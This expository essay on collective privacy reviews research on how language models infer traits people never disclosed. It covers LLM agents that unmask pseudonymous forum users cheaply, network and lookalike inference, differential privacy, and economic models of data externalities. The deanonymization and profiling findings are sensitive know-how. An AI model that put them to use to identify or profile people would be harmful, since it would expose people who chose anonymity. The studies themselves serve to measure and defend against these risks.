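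Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, proved that the success they could guarantee a group shrinks as privacy protection gets stronger, and they found the same pattern in experiments on several data sets. This protection would make it harder for a model to reveal what one freelancer wrote, but also harder for freelancers to change how the model ranks them. They found that a group can still succeed under strict privacy settings, but it generally needs more members because the protection limits each person's influence.

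## What can be inferred about people who did not share

A company that lacks a fact about someone can often estimate it from other data. Suppose the woman who asked ChatGPT about a symptom deletes the chat and never mentions her illness online again. A company might still guess that she is ill from traces she leaves, such as a request for help with a sick-leave email, or from her contacts, such as a sister who posts about their hospital visits. It might also learn what strangers who have disclosed the same illness tend to buy, and look for those purchases in her records. She can leave fewer traces and ask her sister to post less, but she can't find the strangers to ask them not to share.

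### A person's own traces

Deleting what a chatbot has saved does not stop a model from drawing conclusions. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, the facts a system stores from what a user wrote, from inference, a conclusion about something the user never stated. If someone asks a chatbot to draft a short sick-leave email, a language model could make plausible guesses about her job, her relationship with her manager and her health, even though she described none of them. Several products let users read and delete saved memories, but users rarely see inferences. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users some inferences from their own histories, the participants were more often curious than distressed. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences.

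*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could already infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles, with first guesses that were right up to 85% of the time. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran an older model, GPT-4o, on the comments of 208 Reddit users, leaving out comments that directly gave away the answers. The system was right about sex 88.5% of the time and about age 80.8% of the time, counting any age range that included the true age.

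For a typical user, the system relied on about 3% of the comments, or roughly a dozen out of an average of 450. Deleting those comments lowered the success rate more than deleting the same number at random, so people could partly protect themselves if they knew which comments to delete.

People usually fail to hide a personal trait by rewriting a text. Participants in Wang and Feamster's study did little better than chance at judging what a text reveals. When they were told which trait to hide and asked to rewrite the text, they blocked the inference only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was the most common approach and worked worst, while vaguer or more ambiguous wording worked better. ChatGPT did better at the same task, but anyone who uses it this way has to send the original text to a chatbot company first.

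Chat histories reveal a good deal about people even without direct statements about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess three traits from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it picks that group.

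| Trait | Model's score | Score from always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The first 5% of a user's history was typically enough to infer country and gender. Some of these inferences were easy, since a person who writes in Portuguese probably lives in Brazil. The model's mistakes were systematic. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

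People who withhold a trait can still be harmed in two ways. A model may infer the trait correctly and expose them, or infer it wrongly and treat them as someone they are not. For example, if an advertising system takes a Pakistani programmer for an American man, she has kept her gender private but may never see the job advertisements meant for her, and she can't correct an inference that nobody shows her.

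Health conversations may reveal even more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. However, invented patients may give clearer hints than real ones. Models also do worse with some traits than with others. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models tested on 555 real interviews had limited success at inferring personality as psychologists measure it.

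### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people post under a pseudonym so that they can discuss things they would not share under their own names. A skilled investigator could often identify them, but seldom had a reason to spend the hours it would take. Language models make the search much faster.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarized the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the summaries. They then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each user. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. In nearly all the remaining cases, it identified nobody. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

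The sample makes the agent look more successful than it would be against people who are trying to hide. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they chose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages from their public profiles. People who do that have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of them, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

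Partly redacted interviews published by Anthropic offer a more realistic test. Lermen and colleagues used the agent to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it got 9 right and 2 wrong. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also included other workers, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). That is probably an undercount, because nobody has a list of the true identities, but it suggests that the risk is greatest for people whose work has left a distinctive public record.

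Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit, so that they could check models' guesses against known identities. The best models named 47% to 48% of them. Masking names, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of transcripts that models had identified, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them after masking. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. Like the Hacker News users, these people had chosen to be findable, so the rates do not apply to everyone who speaks anonymously.

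Even so, an attacker does not need a high success rate. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the histories of Reddit users in two and tried to match the halves. They estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of the matches while being right 90% of the time. A person can lower the odds of being matched by posting less or using separate accounts for separate subjects, but other people may already have copied their old posts.

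### What contacts reveal

Friends often have things in common, so a company that knows a person's friends can guess things about that person. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested this by trying to predict the sexual orientation of users of Friendster, a social network that came before Facebook. It used 3.4 million public profiles saved by the Internet Archive.

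The researchers started with people who had joined the network but kept private whether they were interested in men, women or both. About a million users had stated this. The researchers hid some of these answers at random, trained a classifier on the rest, and predicted the hidden ones, mainly from information about friends, friends of friends and one step beyond. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones.

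For each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of users who disclosed, the prediction score rose by about 0.024 for gay men but only 0.002 for straight men. Other people's disclosures therefore reduced the privacy of gay men who kept quiet far more than that of straight men who did. The effect varied between minorities, as the classifier identified only 2% to 4% of gay women.

Once about 30% of users had disclosed, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers drew a different random set of disclosers, so any one friend's choice to stay silent made little difference.

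Sarigol and colleagues then simulated predictions about people who had not joined Friendster. Friendster numbered its users in the order they signed up, so they could treat early users as members and later ones as outsiders who appeared only in members' contact lists. Predictions about the outsiders improved as the membership grew, and improved slightly more when a larger share of members uploaded their contacts.

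These predictions were imprecise. In one set-up, the classifier was right about 52% of outsiders who had at least one friend on the network, but straight men made up about 47% of the people in the sample whose orientation was known, so guessing "straight man" every time would have been right nearly as often. The study is better evidence that outsiders lose privacy as a network grows than that a company could have profiled them reliably in 2014. However, the researchers used standard methods and describe their results as a lower bound.

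They did not show that any company had built such profiles, but companies did hold data that could be used to build them. In 2013 a fault at Facebook revealed that the company had been storing email addresses and phone numbers from contact lists that other people had uploaded. Similarly, when a man describes a friend's depression to a chatbot, the chatbot company may hold facts about someone who has never used its product.

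### How predictable friends make each other

The most quoted figure on this subject comes from *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019), which found that a person's social ties alone provide 95% of the accuracy that anyone could achieve in predicting that person. The paper analyzed about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most often. It calculated how well an ideal algorithm could guess the next word a person would write, but made no actual predictions about these people.

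They began with entropy, written h, which measures the average uncertainty about the next word in bits. A typical user's own past posts left about 6.6 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing at random among 2^6.6, or about 97, words. Twitter users had vocabularies of about 5,000 words on average, so past posts narrow the choice a great deal. A result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy:

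h ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

Here Π is the share of words that the algorithm guesses correctly and N is the size of the vocabulary. H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right, and the last term is the most uncertainty that can remain about the word when the guess is wrong. If Π is too high, the right-hand side falls below h and the inequality fails, so the highest possible Π is the one that makes the two sides equal. With h = 6.6 and N = 5,000, this maximum is about 54%, close to the 53% average that Bagrow and colleagues report.

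The researchers then replaced the person's own posts with those of their contacts. The posts of eight or nine contacts gave as high a limit as the person's own posts did. Extending the curve to a very large number of contacts gave a limit of 60.8%, and adding the person's own posts raised it to 64.0%. Dividing 60.8 by 64.0 gives the 95%.

This figure compares two upper limits, not the results of working profiles. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that such limits help researchers judge how much an algorithm could improve. Knowing a limit does not provide an algorithm that reaches it. A company that could guess many of a woman's next words might also still not know whether she is ill.

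Part of the 95% also does not come from friendship. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts with random strangers, or with random posts from the same hours, the limit still reached 51.2%, because people use common English phrases and talk about the same news. Real contacts added 9.6 points to that baseline, while contacts and the person's own posts together added 12.8. By this measure, contacts provide about 75% of the predictability that is specific to the person.

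That is still a lot for someone who has deleted an account, although it may shrink over time. The researchers note that friends change after a person leaves and can no longer talk to that person on the platform, so what their posts reveal about the person gradually goes out of date.

### What strangers reveal

A company can also learn about a person from people she has never met. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the American retailer Target tried to find out which of its customers were pregnant. A few customers had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for shopping habits that set these women apart, then searched for the same habits in the records of customers who had not told Target they were pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose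 a fact effectively make that choice for everyone who resembles them.

Refusing to answer a question may not stop a service from estimating the answer. Suppose 400 job-seekers with the same age range, occupation and type of neighbourhood tell a recruitment service whether they expect to take leave to care for a child or relative, and 320 say yes. The service learns that 80% of people with this profile plan to take leave, so it also gives an 80% score to another job-seeker with the same profile who refused to answer.

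Her score barely depends on any one of the 400. It changes a lot only if many of them withdraw and those who withdraw differ from those who stay.

| Who withdraws | People left | Planning leave | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 320 | 80.0% |
| One person who plans leave | 399 | 319 | 79.9% |
| One person who does not | 399 | 320 | 80.2% |
| A random half of the 400 | 200 | 160 | 80.0% |
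| Half of those who plan leave | 240 | 160 | 66.7% |

In the last case, withdrawing lowers her score by about 13 points. But everyone who withdrew planned to take leave, so if the service later checks who went on leave, it will find that people who refuse to answer are especially likely to take it. It could then count her refusal in her score, and she would be worse off than if nobody had withdrawn.

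The service doesn't need many people to disclose. With 400 answers from a representative sample, the 80% is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. If 100,000 job-seekers have the same profile, answers from 0.4% of them are enough to estimate the rate among the rest this closely. When the people who disclose aren't representative, the score is less accurate, which doesn't necessarily help anyone. Even if the 80% is exactly right for the group, she may be one of the 20% who don't plan to take leave. An employer who rejects her because of the score has then misjudged her, and her refusal to answer has left the score uncorrected.

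Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that rules about consent to collection cannot prevent this harm. The 400 validly agreed to share their own data, and the service never collected the refuser's answer. As more people like her share their data, a company also has less reason to pay for hers. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a rule has to govern the inference to protect her, for example by banning its use in hiring or by limiting the data that make it possible.

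### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which can weaken a group's influence on a model, is the leading technical method for protecting individuals in a data set. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) covers the standard definition. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data, and a computation M that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

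Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This means that no result can be much more likely with one person's data than without it. The number ε limits the difference, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If ε is 1, the probability can be up to about 2.7 times as high.

The recruitment service could meet this standard by adding random noise to its count of 320. One person's answer can change the count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε is enough. If ε is 0.1, the average size is 10 people, or 2.5 percentage points. The published figure would fall between 77.5% and 82.5% nearly two times out of three. Someone who saw it could learn almost nothing about how a particular person among the 400 answered, beyond what the group's overall pattern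 suggests.

Differential privacy does not help the woman who refused, although Darapaneni and colleagues list it among the remedies for inferences about people who did not disclose. Her data were never in the count, so the result cannot depend on them, which is the strongest protection differential privacy can offer. The service still scores her at about 80%. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that learns job candidates' secrets after deployment, even though its developers trained it with differential privacy.

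This gap follows from the definition of differential privacy, which compares what happens with and without one person's data and so leaves researchers free to learn general facts. An older approach compared what an outsider knew about a person before and after a data release. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), that comparison treats anything learned from the data as a privacy violation, even the general fact that smoking causes cancer.

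Differential privacy's guarantee also weakens as the group grows. For k people who act together, their data can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, that factor is 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. If all 400 job-seekers refused, the service would lose the pattern entirely, but differential privacy is not designed to hide what a whole group reveals.

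### Whether learning about groups is a privacy harm

The economist Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, argues that differential privacy can leave people worse off as a group because it removes each person's own reason to refuse to share data. In his example, employers want to avoid hiring people who will have care responsibilities, so job-seekers keep quiet about their plans. Once they are assured that answering a differentially private survey carries no personal risk, they all answer. Employers learn how care plans relate to visible features, such as those on a CV, and use the pattern to screen out future parents. Kasy compares this to subsidising carbon emissions to make up for the harm of climate change. Each person's emissions do that person almost no harm, and the subsidy encourages everyone to emit more.

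In this example, the guarantee also gives the employer a much more accurate estimate. If only 20 representative people had answered without the guarantee, the 80% estimate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 400 answers, the margin is about 4 points, or about 8 after the survey adds privacy noise with ε at 0.1.

The argument depends on people refusing to share without the guarantee and trusting it once they have it. That may hold for job-seekers or people filling in a census form. It is less likely to hold for chatbot users, since many already share their conversations by default, and many of those Kwesi and colleagues surveyed doubted that privacy controls would do what companies promised. If nearly everyone shares anyway, differential privacy leads to few new disclosures and still protects the people who share. Staying silent might not have protected the job-seekers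 either, because without the guarantee, those with no care plans would have a reason to say so, and employers could become suspicious of everyone who didn't answer.

Dwork and Nissim, who helped invent differential privacy, argue with Bun, Desfontaines and other colleagues in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that predictions of this kind do not violate privacy. They were answering critics of a method that predicts people's ethnicity from their names and where they live. They compare it to medical research. A study showing that smoking causes cancer lets a doctor warn a smoker who never took part, without revealing any participant's medical records. The ethnicity prediction also changes if the person moves to a different neighbourhood, so they see it as a fact about names and places, not about the person.

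Data sharing also benefits people who share nothing. If researchers learn from 400 patients that a certain symptom usually comes before a heart attack, a doctor can use that finding to treat a patient who refused to join the study. Collecting less data would have helped the job-seeker but left this patient worse off. Kasy accepts that some uses of data help the people it describes, and wants those people to decide together which uses to allow.

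The medical comparison works less well when the pattern concerns a particular list of people. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) considers an advertiser that learns that the science fiction readers in its audience have a high rate of cancer. Science fiction does not cause cancer, so the advertiser has learned something about those readers' health and nothing about medicine. It can then apply the result to each of them, and they will probably never know. Differential privacy allows this because it was designed to let people learn about groups, so the paper proposes a different standard, attribute privacy, to protect sensitive facts about an audience as a whole.

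Eleven of the 13 panellists for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) agreed that a data set can meaningfully disclose attributes only of people who are in it. They said that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework. The panel also noted a legal argument that such predictions could count as privacy violations, though a ban in the United States would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

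Both sides accept that a company can learn the pattern while protecting each participant, but they disagree about whether to call the result a privacy violation or science. Calling it a privacy violation would condemn the smoking study along with the hiring screen. But the employer's use of the result is not justified just because learning the pattern counts as science. A city could use the same 80% estimate to decide where to open nurseries, and the job-seeker might welcome that. Her refusal to answer does not affect either use, so whether the estimate helps or harms her depends on rules about what employers and cities may do with it.

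## Why people share too much when their data reveal others

If refusing to answer a survey barely protects a job-seeker, she has little reason to turn down even a small payment for answering. Her answers also reveal a little more to the recruitment service about people like her, so they have less reason to refuse. Economists call the effect of one person's sharing on others a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which this effect lowers the price of data and people sell data whose sharing does more harm than good.

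### A market with two users

In the model, an online platform tries to predict a trait of each user, such as how much they would pay for a product. With no data, its best guess is the average, and the expected squared error of that guess is the trait's variance. Data reduce the error, and the model defines leaked information as the size of the reduction:

I_i = variance of user i's trait − expected squared error of the platform's best estimate

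If a user's trait has a variance of 1, leaked information ranges from 0, when the platform knows nothing about the user, to 1, when it knows the trait exactly. Other people's data can also increase the leaked information if their traits are correlated with the user's.

Each user has a value of privacy, v_i, which is the dollars they lose per unit of information leaked about them. If I_i units are leaked, a user who sells data at price p_i ends up with p_i − v_i × I_i. A user who refuses gets no payment and still loses v_i × I_i, though I_i is then usually smaller. The platform earns $1 per unit of information leaked about anyone and makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer of cash or a free service. Payments only move money between the platform and its users, so the total surplus is the sum of (1 − v_i) × I_i over all users. Leaked information raises the total when it concerns someone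 whose v_i is below 1 and lowers it when v_i is above 1.

Suppose the platform has two users, Ana and Ben. Ana cares little about privacy (v = 0.5) and Ben cares a lot (v = 3). Their traits have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and each person's data reveal that person's own trait exactly. If Ana sells, the platform also learns ρ² = 0.81 units about Ben, so by refusing he protects only the remaining 0.19. Once one of them shares, the platform can buy the other's data for

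p_i = v_i × (1 − ρ²)

This comes to about $0.10 for Ana and $0.57 for Ben, who would have asked for $3 if Ana's data had revealed nothing about him.

| | Nobody sells | Only Ana sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to Ana | $0 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Payment to Ben | $0 | $0 | $0.57 |
| Ana's gain or loss | $0 | $0 | −$0.41 |
| Ben's gain or loss | $0 | −$2.43 | −$2.43 |
| Platform's profit | $0 | $1.31 | $1.34 |
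| Total surplus | $0 | −$1.12 | −$1.50 |

Once Ana sells her data, Ben loses $2.43 whether or not he sells his. If he refuses, he loses 3 × 0.81 = $2.43. If he sells, he loses 3 × 1 = $3 but receives $0.57. The platform makes slightly more by buying from both, so both sell. Ana, Ben and the platform are then $1.50 worse off in total than if nobody had sold any data.

Ana and Ben would both do better if they both refused to sell their data. This outcome would be stable at these low prices, because Ana would want $0.50 for her data if Ben were not selling. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are stable, users settle on the one that suits the platform. The assumption matters little to Ben, because the platform could offer Ana $0.50, which is enough for her whatever he does, and he would still lose $2.43.

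Ben could also pay Ana not to sell. Her data alone are worth $1.81 to the platform, and he would give up to $2.43 to stop the sale, so he could outbid it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. According to *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy* (Bonatti, 2023), scholars have applied this reasoning to data and concluded that giving people ownership of their data would lead to the right amount of sharing. Bonatti doubts this, partly because of data externalities. Two neighbours could strike such a deal, but a chatbot user can't find and pay the thousands of strangers whose data reveal something about them.

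### Low prices and excess sharing

With more users, the platform still pays each seller only for what that person's data add to what it has already learned from others. That contribution shrinks as more people sell, so prices fall, and the platform's total payment can fall too. If Ben were like Ana, with v = 0.5, the platform would pay $0.50 for one person's data but only $0.19 for both.

Prices are therefore a poor guide to how much people value privacy. Someone who took the $0.57 Ben accepted as what his privacy is worth to him would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

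In the model, everyone whose value of privacy, v, is 1 or less sells their data. This does no damage if the data of people who value privacy more are uncorrelated with everyone else's. But if even one of them has data correlated with a seller's and values privacy highly enough, the market leads to too much sharing.

People can also share too much when everyone values privacy highly. If Ana and Ben both had v = 5, each would sell for $0.95 once the other did. The platform would pay $1.90 for information worth $2, and Ana and Ben would each lose $4.05 overall. At v = 6, the platform would have to pay $2.28, so it would buy nothing and both would keep their privacy. Ben's strong preference for privacy can protect him only if the people who resemble him also have that preference.

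Closing the market raises total welfare when the harm to people who value privacy highly outweighs the gains from everyone else's data. Closing it helps in Ana and Ben's case because her sale creates a net gain of at most $0.50 from information about her and a net loss of 2 × 0.81 = $1.62 from information about him. Acemoglu and colleagues show that weak correlations between people can be enough. In one of their examples, ten people have v = 0.9, ten others have a higher value, and the data are noisy. If the second group has v = 5, then by their formula closing the market helps once the correlation between members of different groups reaches about 0.08. At that level, one person's trait explains less than 1% of the variation in another's.

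The example favours closing the market, because a unit of information about someone in the first group adds only $0.10 to the total. If that group had v = 0.5, the same formula would require a correlation of about 0.18. Closing the market also stops every useful sale.

### Why competition does not solve the problem

Ben could move to a rival platform to get away from people whose data expose him. Acemoglu and colleagues study two platforms that compete for users, each learning only from its own members. As on a social network, people get more out of a platform when more of the others are on it. When some users move as Ben would, everyone is left with a smaller network, and total welfare can be lower than under a monopoly.

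Competition between platforms works better when people benefit greatly from being on the same network. Everyone can then join a single platform that avoids harmful data purchases because its members would otherwise leave together, though worse outcomes are still possible. The model may also overstate how much switching AI companies protects people, since a company that trains on public web pages can learn about people who have never used its products.

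### Taxes and a trusted intermediary

One remedy in the model is a tax on each data sale, set separately for each person. In the example, the regulator only has to tax Ana. A tax of more than about $1.34 on the sale of her data eliminates the platform's profit, and without her data the platform would have to pay Ben $3 for information worth $1.81. Ana is taxed because her cheap data expose Ben, even though she minds sharing least. To set such taxes in a real market, a regulator would need to know how much each person values privacy and how each person's data relate to everyone else's.

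A uniform tax on all data sales requires less information. A high enough tax closes the market, which here raises the total from −$1.50 to zero. But if Ana's data revealed nothing about Ben, the same tax would block a sale that creates $0.50 of value. Zweifel-Keegan sees few data taxes so far but notes that strict bans and limits are appearing more often in US state bills.

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a third remedy, in which everyone gives their data to a trusted intermediary. Before passing on a seller's data, the intermediary removes the part that is correlated with the data of people who don't want to sell. In the example, it could send the platform Ana's trait minus 0.9 times Ben's. That number is uncorrelated with Ben's trait, so the platform learns nothing about him. It learns 0.19 units about Ana and pays her about $0.10, and the total surplus becomes positive, at about $0.10.

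Acemoglu and colleagues state that this procedure leaves the information about sellers unchanged, but that can't be true here. Anyone who knew Ana's trait exactly could predict much of Ben's, so protecting him removes 81% of what her data reveal about her. The intermediary also needs Ben's data to do the calculation, even though he doesn't want to share them. They acknowledge that the scheme depends on complete trust, and suggest a simpler version that removes correlations between broad classes of users, or a rule that lets people decide whether a company may use other people's data to target them.

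### When customers understand everything

In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) assume that customers fully understand the consequences of consent and find that they still share too much. Acemoglu and colleagues focus on people who value privacy differently, whereas the customers in this model suffer equally from data collection and differ in how much they value the service. A single company sells the service and chooses which types of data to collect, only some of which reveal things about people who don't use the service.

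Suppose that collecting one type of data harms each user by $10 in lost privacy and each non-user by $6, and earns the company $5 per user. A customer who leaves still loses $6 of privacy, so the company can keep its customers by cutting its price by $4, and it makes $1 on each. If everyone uses the service, society loses $5 per person. If the data revealed nothing about non-users, the company would have to cut its price by $10 to keep its customers, so it would not collect the data. Choi and colleagues conclude that the company collects too much of the data that expose others and, in many cases, too little of the data that don't.

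Asking for explicit consent does not help if the company can reward people for giving it. It can raise the price by $4 and offer a $4 discount to everyone who opts in, so those customers pay the same as before. If the law bans such discounts, customers refuse unless the data also improve the service by more than $4. If the improvement were worth $4.50, everyone would agree, although the total benefit of $9.50 would still be less than the $10 cost. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest banning the collection of some data that strongly affect others. The GDPR already goes part of the way, since it does not treat consent as freely given if a company withholds or degrades its service for people who refuse.

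Smaller companies can cause the same problem. A small website may have too little data to make collection worthwhile, but a data broker that pools data from many sites can pay the site enough to make it worthwhile. Choi and colleagues find that too many such sites can then enter the market.

### When sharing helps other people

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that leaked information never benefits the person it concerns, except through the platform's payment. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, drop this assumption. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers, sells the data to a company that sets prices, and shares the data with the consumers. Consumers gain because other people's data help them work out what a product is worth to them, and lose because the company can charge them closer to the most they would pay.

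Let G be the share of the variation in a consumer's true willingness to pay that a set of data explains. The effect on a consumer of everyone sharing, before any payment, is

½ × (G of all data − G of the consumer's own data) − ⅜ × G of all data

The first part is the gain from better choices, and the second is the loss from better-targeted prices. The payment needed to persuade one consumer to share is ⅜ × (G of all data − G of everyone else's data), where the difference in parentheses is what that consumer's data add to the company's knowledge.

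Bergemann and colleagues describe two extreme cases. In one, consumers all have the same taste, and here each already knows it exactly. In the other, patients are considering a therapy. They have different needs but make the same mistake about its risks, and comparing their views lets each patient correct it. Suppose a patient's own view explains 10% of the variation in what the therapy is worth to them. With very many consumers, the amounts per person in the model's units are:

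| | Same taste, already known | Different needs, same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's gain before payment | −0.375 | 0.075 |
| Company's gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total gain | −0.125 | 0.325 |
| Payment needed | 0 | 0.375 |
| Does the intermediary trade? | Yes | No |

When sharing data does harm, consumers still sell their data for almost nothing, because other people's data have already revealed their tastes. When sharing would help, the sale fails because a patient who refuses can still learn from everyone else's data and avoids a personalized price, and so asks for more than the company would pay.

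Bergemann and colleagues also find that the intermediary earns more from anonymised data. The company can't set a separate price for each person, but it can still adjust its price to the market as a whole. If consumers' errors are independent, the payment per person falls towards zero as the number of consumers grows, and the total payment stays below a fixed limit. For example, if the variances of the individual parts of people's tastes and errors sum to 0.8, the intermediary pays at most 0.9 in total, whether it has a thousand consumers or a billion. Its profit grows in proportion to their number.

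They suggest this could explain why people give up data for small rewards, but the explanation fits the MIT pizza result poorly because those students gave away their friends' data.

### The case for more sharing

Many economists think that markets produce too little data sharing. Jones and Tonetti (2019) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that any number of companies can use the same data at once without using them up. If each hospital trains skin cancer detection software only on images of its own patients, the software will be worse than if everyone could use all the images. But a hospital may not gain enough from selling its images to make them widely available, and a company may hoard its data for fear of helping a competitor.

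In a simple version of Jones and Tonetti's model, a company's output rises with the amount of data it can use, raised to a power that measures how important data are. If that power were 0.05 and sharing gave each company 100 times as much data per unit it sells, output per company would rise by about 27% with the same number of workers. Jones and Tonetti find that when a government sharply limits data use to protect privacy, the losses may exceed the gains. In their simulations, letting consumers own their data and sell them to many companies comes close to the best outcome.

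Consumer ownership works less well when one person's data reveal information about others. In the earlier example, Ana owns her data and sells them because she ignores Ben's loss. Jones and Tonetti also say they leave out companies' use of data to charge some customers more or to refuse to insure people with health problems.

The benefits of more data also vary. Jones and Tonetti cite research finding that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but only a little with more products in its category. Other research they cite found little evidence that keeping search logs longer made later searches much more accurate. Like the diminishing returns in training AI models, these findings weaken the case for collecting as much data as possible, except where the information is rare.

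Banning data sales can hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) cites a model in which a ban on data sharing leaves users worse off because the platforms' products complement each other.

### What makes the effect positive or negative

Bonatti argues that a data externality can be positive or negative, depending largely on whether the company uses data to create value for customers or to extract it from them. In one of his examples, a customer with taste θ gets a surplus of (θ + λa)², where a is the company's best guess of θ. λ is positive if the company uses its guess to improve the product and negative if it uses it to set the price. Suppose half the customers have a taste of 1 and half a taste of 3. Without data, the company guesses 2 for everyone, and with full data it guesses correctly. If λ is −0.5, full data lower the average surplus from 2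 to 1.25. If λ is 0.5, full data raise it from 10 to 11.25.

Even when a company uses data only to set prices, other people's data can help some customers. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, gives the example of a retailer that shares a shopper's record with an insurer. Other customers value a policy at either $3 or $1. The insurer charges $3 if it thinks a customer has more than a one-in-three chance of valuing the policy at $3, and $1 otherwise.

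An insurer puts the chance for a customer who resembles the shopper at 31%, and would therefore charge that customer $1. In one case out of four, the shopper's record shows a taste for expensive products, and the insurer raises its estimate for this customer to 37.5% and its price to $3. Another customer, who resembles the shopper more closely, starts at 37.5% and would pay $3 if the retailer shared nothing. In the other three cases out of four, the record lowers the insurer's estimate for this second customer to exactly one in three, and the customer pays $1.

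Competition among insurers would shrink these effects, and perfect competition would eliminate them because prices would not depend on what a seller believes about a customer. By contrast, Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition among platforms for users' data could make things worse. Sun also finds that letting customers refuse to have someone else's record used to set their price works better than either a ban or unrestricted sharing. Customers could refuse if they would lose and agree if they would gain, but in practice they would have to know which applied to them.

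### How large the effects are

Few studies have measured how much one person's data sharing harms or benefits other people. Experiments on inference measure how accurately a company can guess undisclosed facts, but not how much the guesses harm people. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies of the GDPR as evidence that data externalities affect decisions to share, but this evidence doesn't show how much harm the externalities cause. Choi and colleagues point to research on the US Do Not Call registry, which lets people opt out of telemarketing, but the harm from unwanted phone calls is a poor guide to the harm from AI systems' inferences.

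According to Zweifel-Keegan, Acquisti's experiments suggest that ads based on extensive data sharing lead consumers to sellers with higher prices and lower quality than the sellers they find through ordinary search ads. That looks more like extracting value than creating it, but the evidence covers only advertising. Car insurance is harder to judge. Choi and colleagues describe insurers that offer a discount to drivers who agree to a tracking device. Careful drivers are more likely to accept, so the insurer treats those who refuse as riskier and may charge them more. Careful drivers who refuse to protect their privacy then pay more because of other people's decisions, while reckless drivers pay something closer to the cost of the accidents they cause.

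Researchers could directly test Acemoglu and colleagues' main prediction by randomly varying how many similar people had already shared their data, then measuring whether people asked a lower price for their own. A lower price would support the model's account of why data are cheap, but it would not show that people were sharing too much, because the price leaves out the privacy they had already lost when others shared theirs.

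## Whether customers can push AI companies to prevent harm

One person's refusal to share data barely changes what an AI company can infer, because the company can use other people's data instead. Leaving a product puts a different kind of pressure on the company, which loses a subscription or an audience for its ads. But customers can push a company towards safety by leaving only if they can see how safe its product is, are harmed themselves or care about those who are, have a better alternative, and leave in large enough numbers to matter to the company. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 tested these requirements, and app-tracking firms recorded its effects daily.

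### The boycott after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

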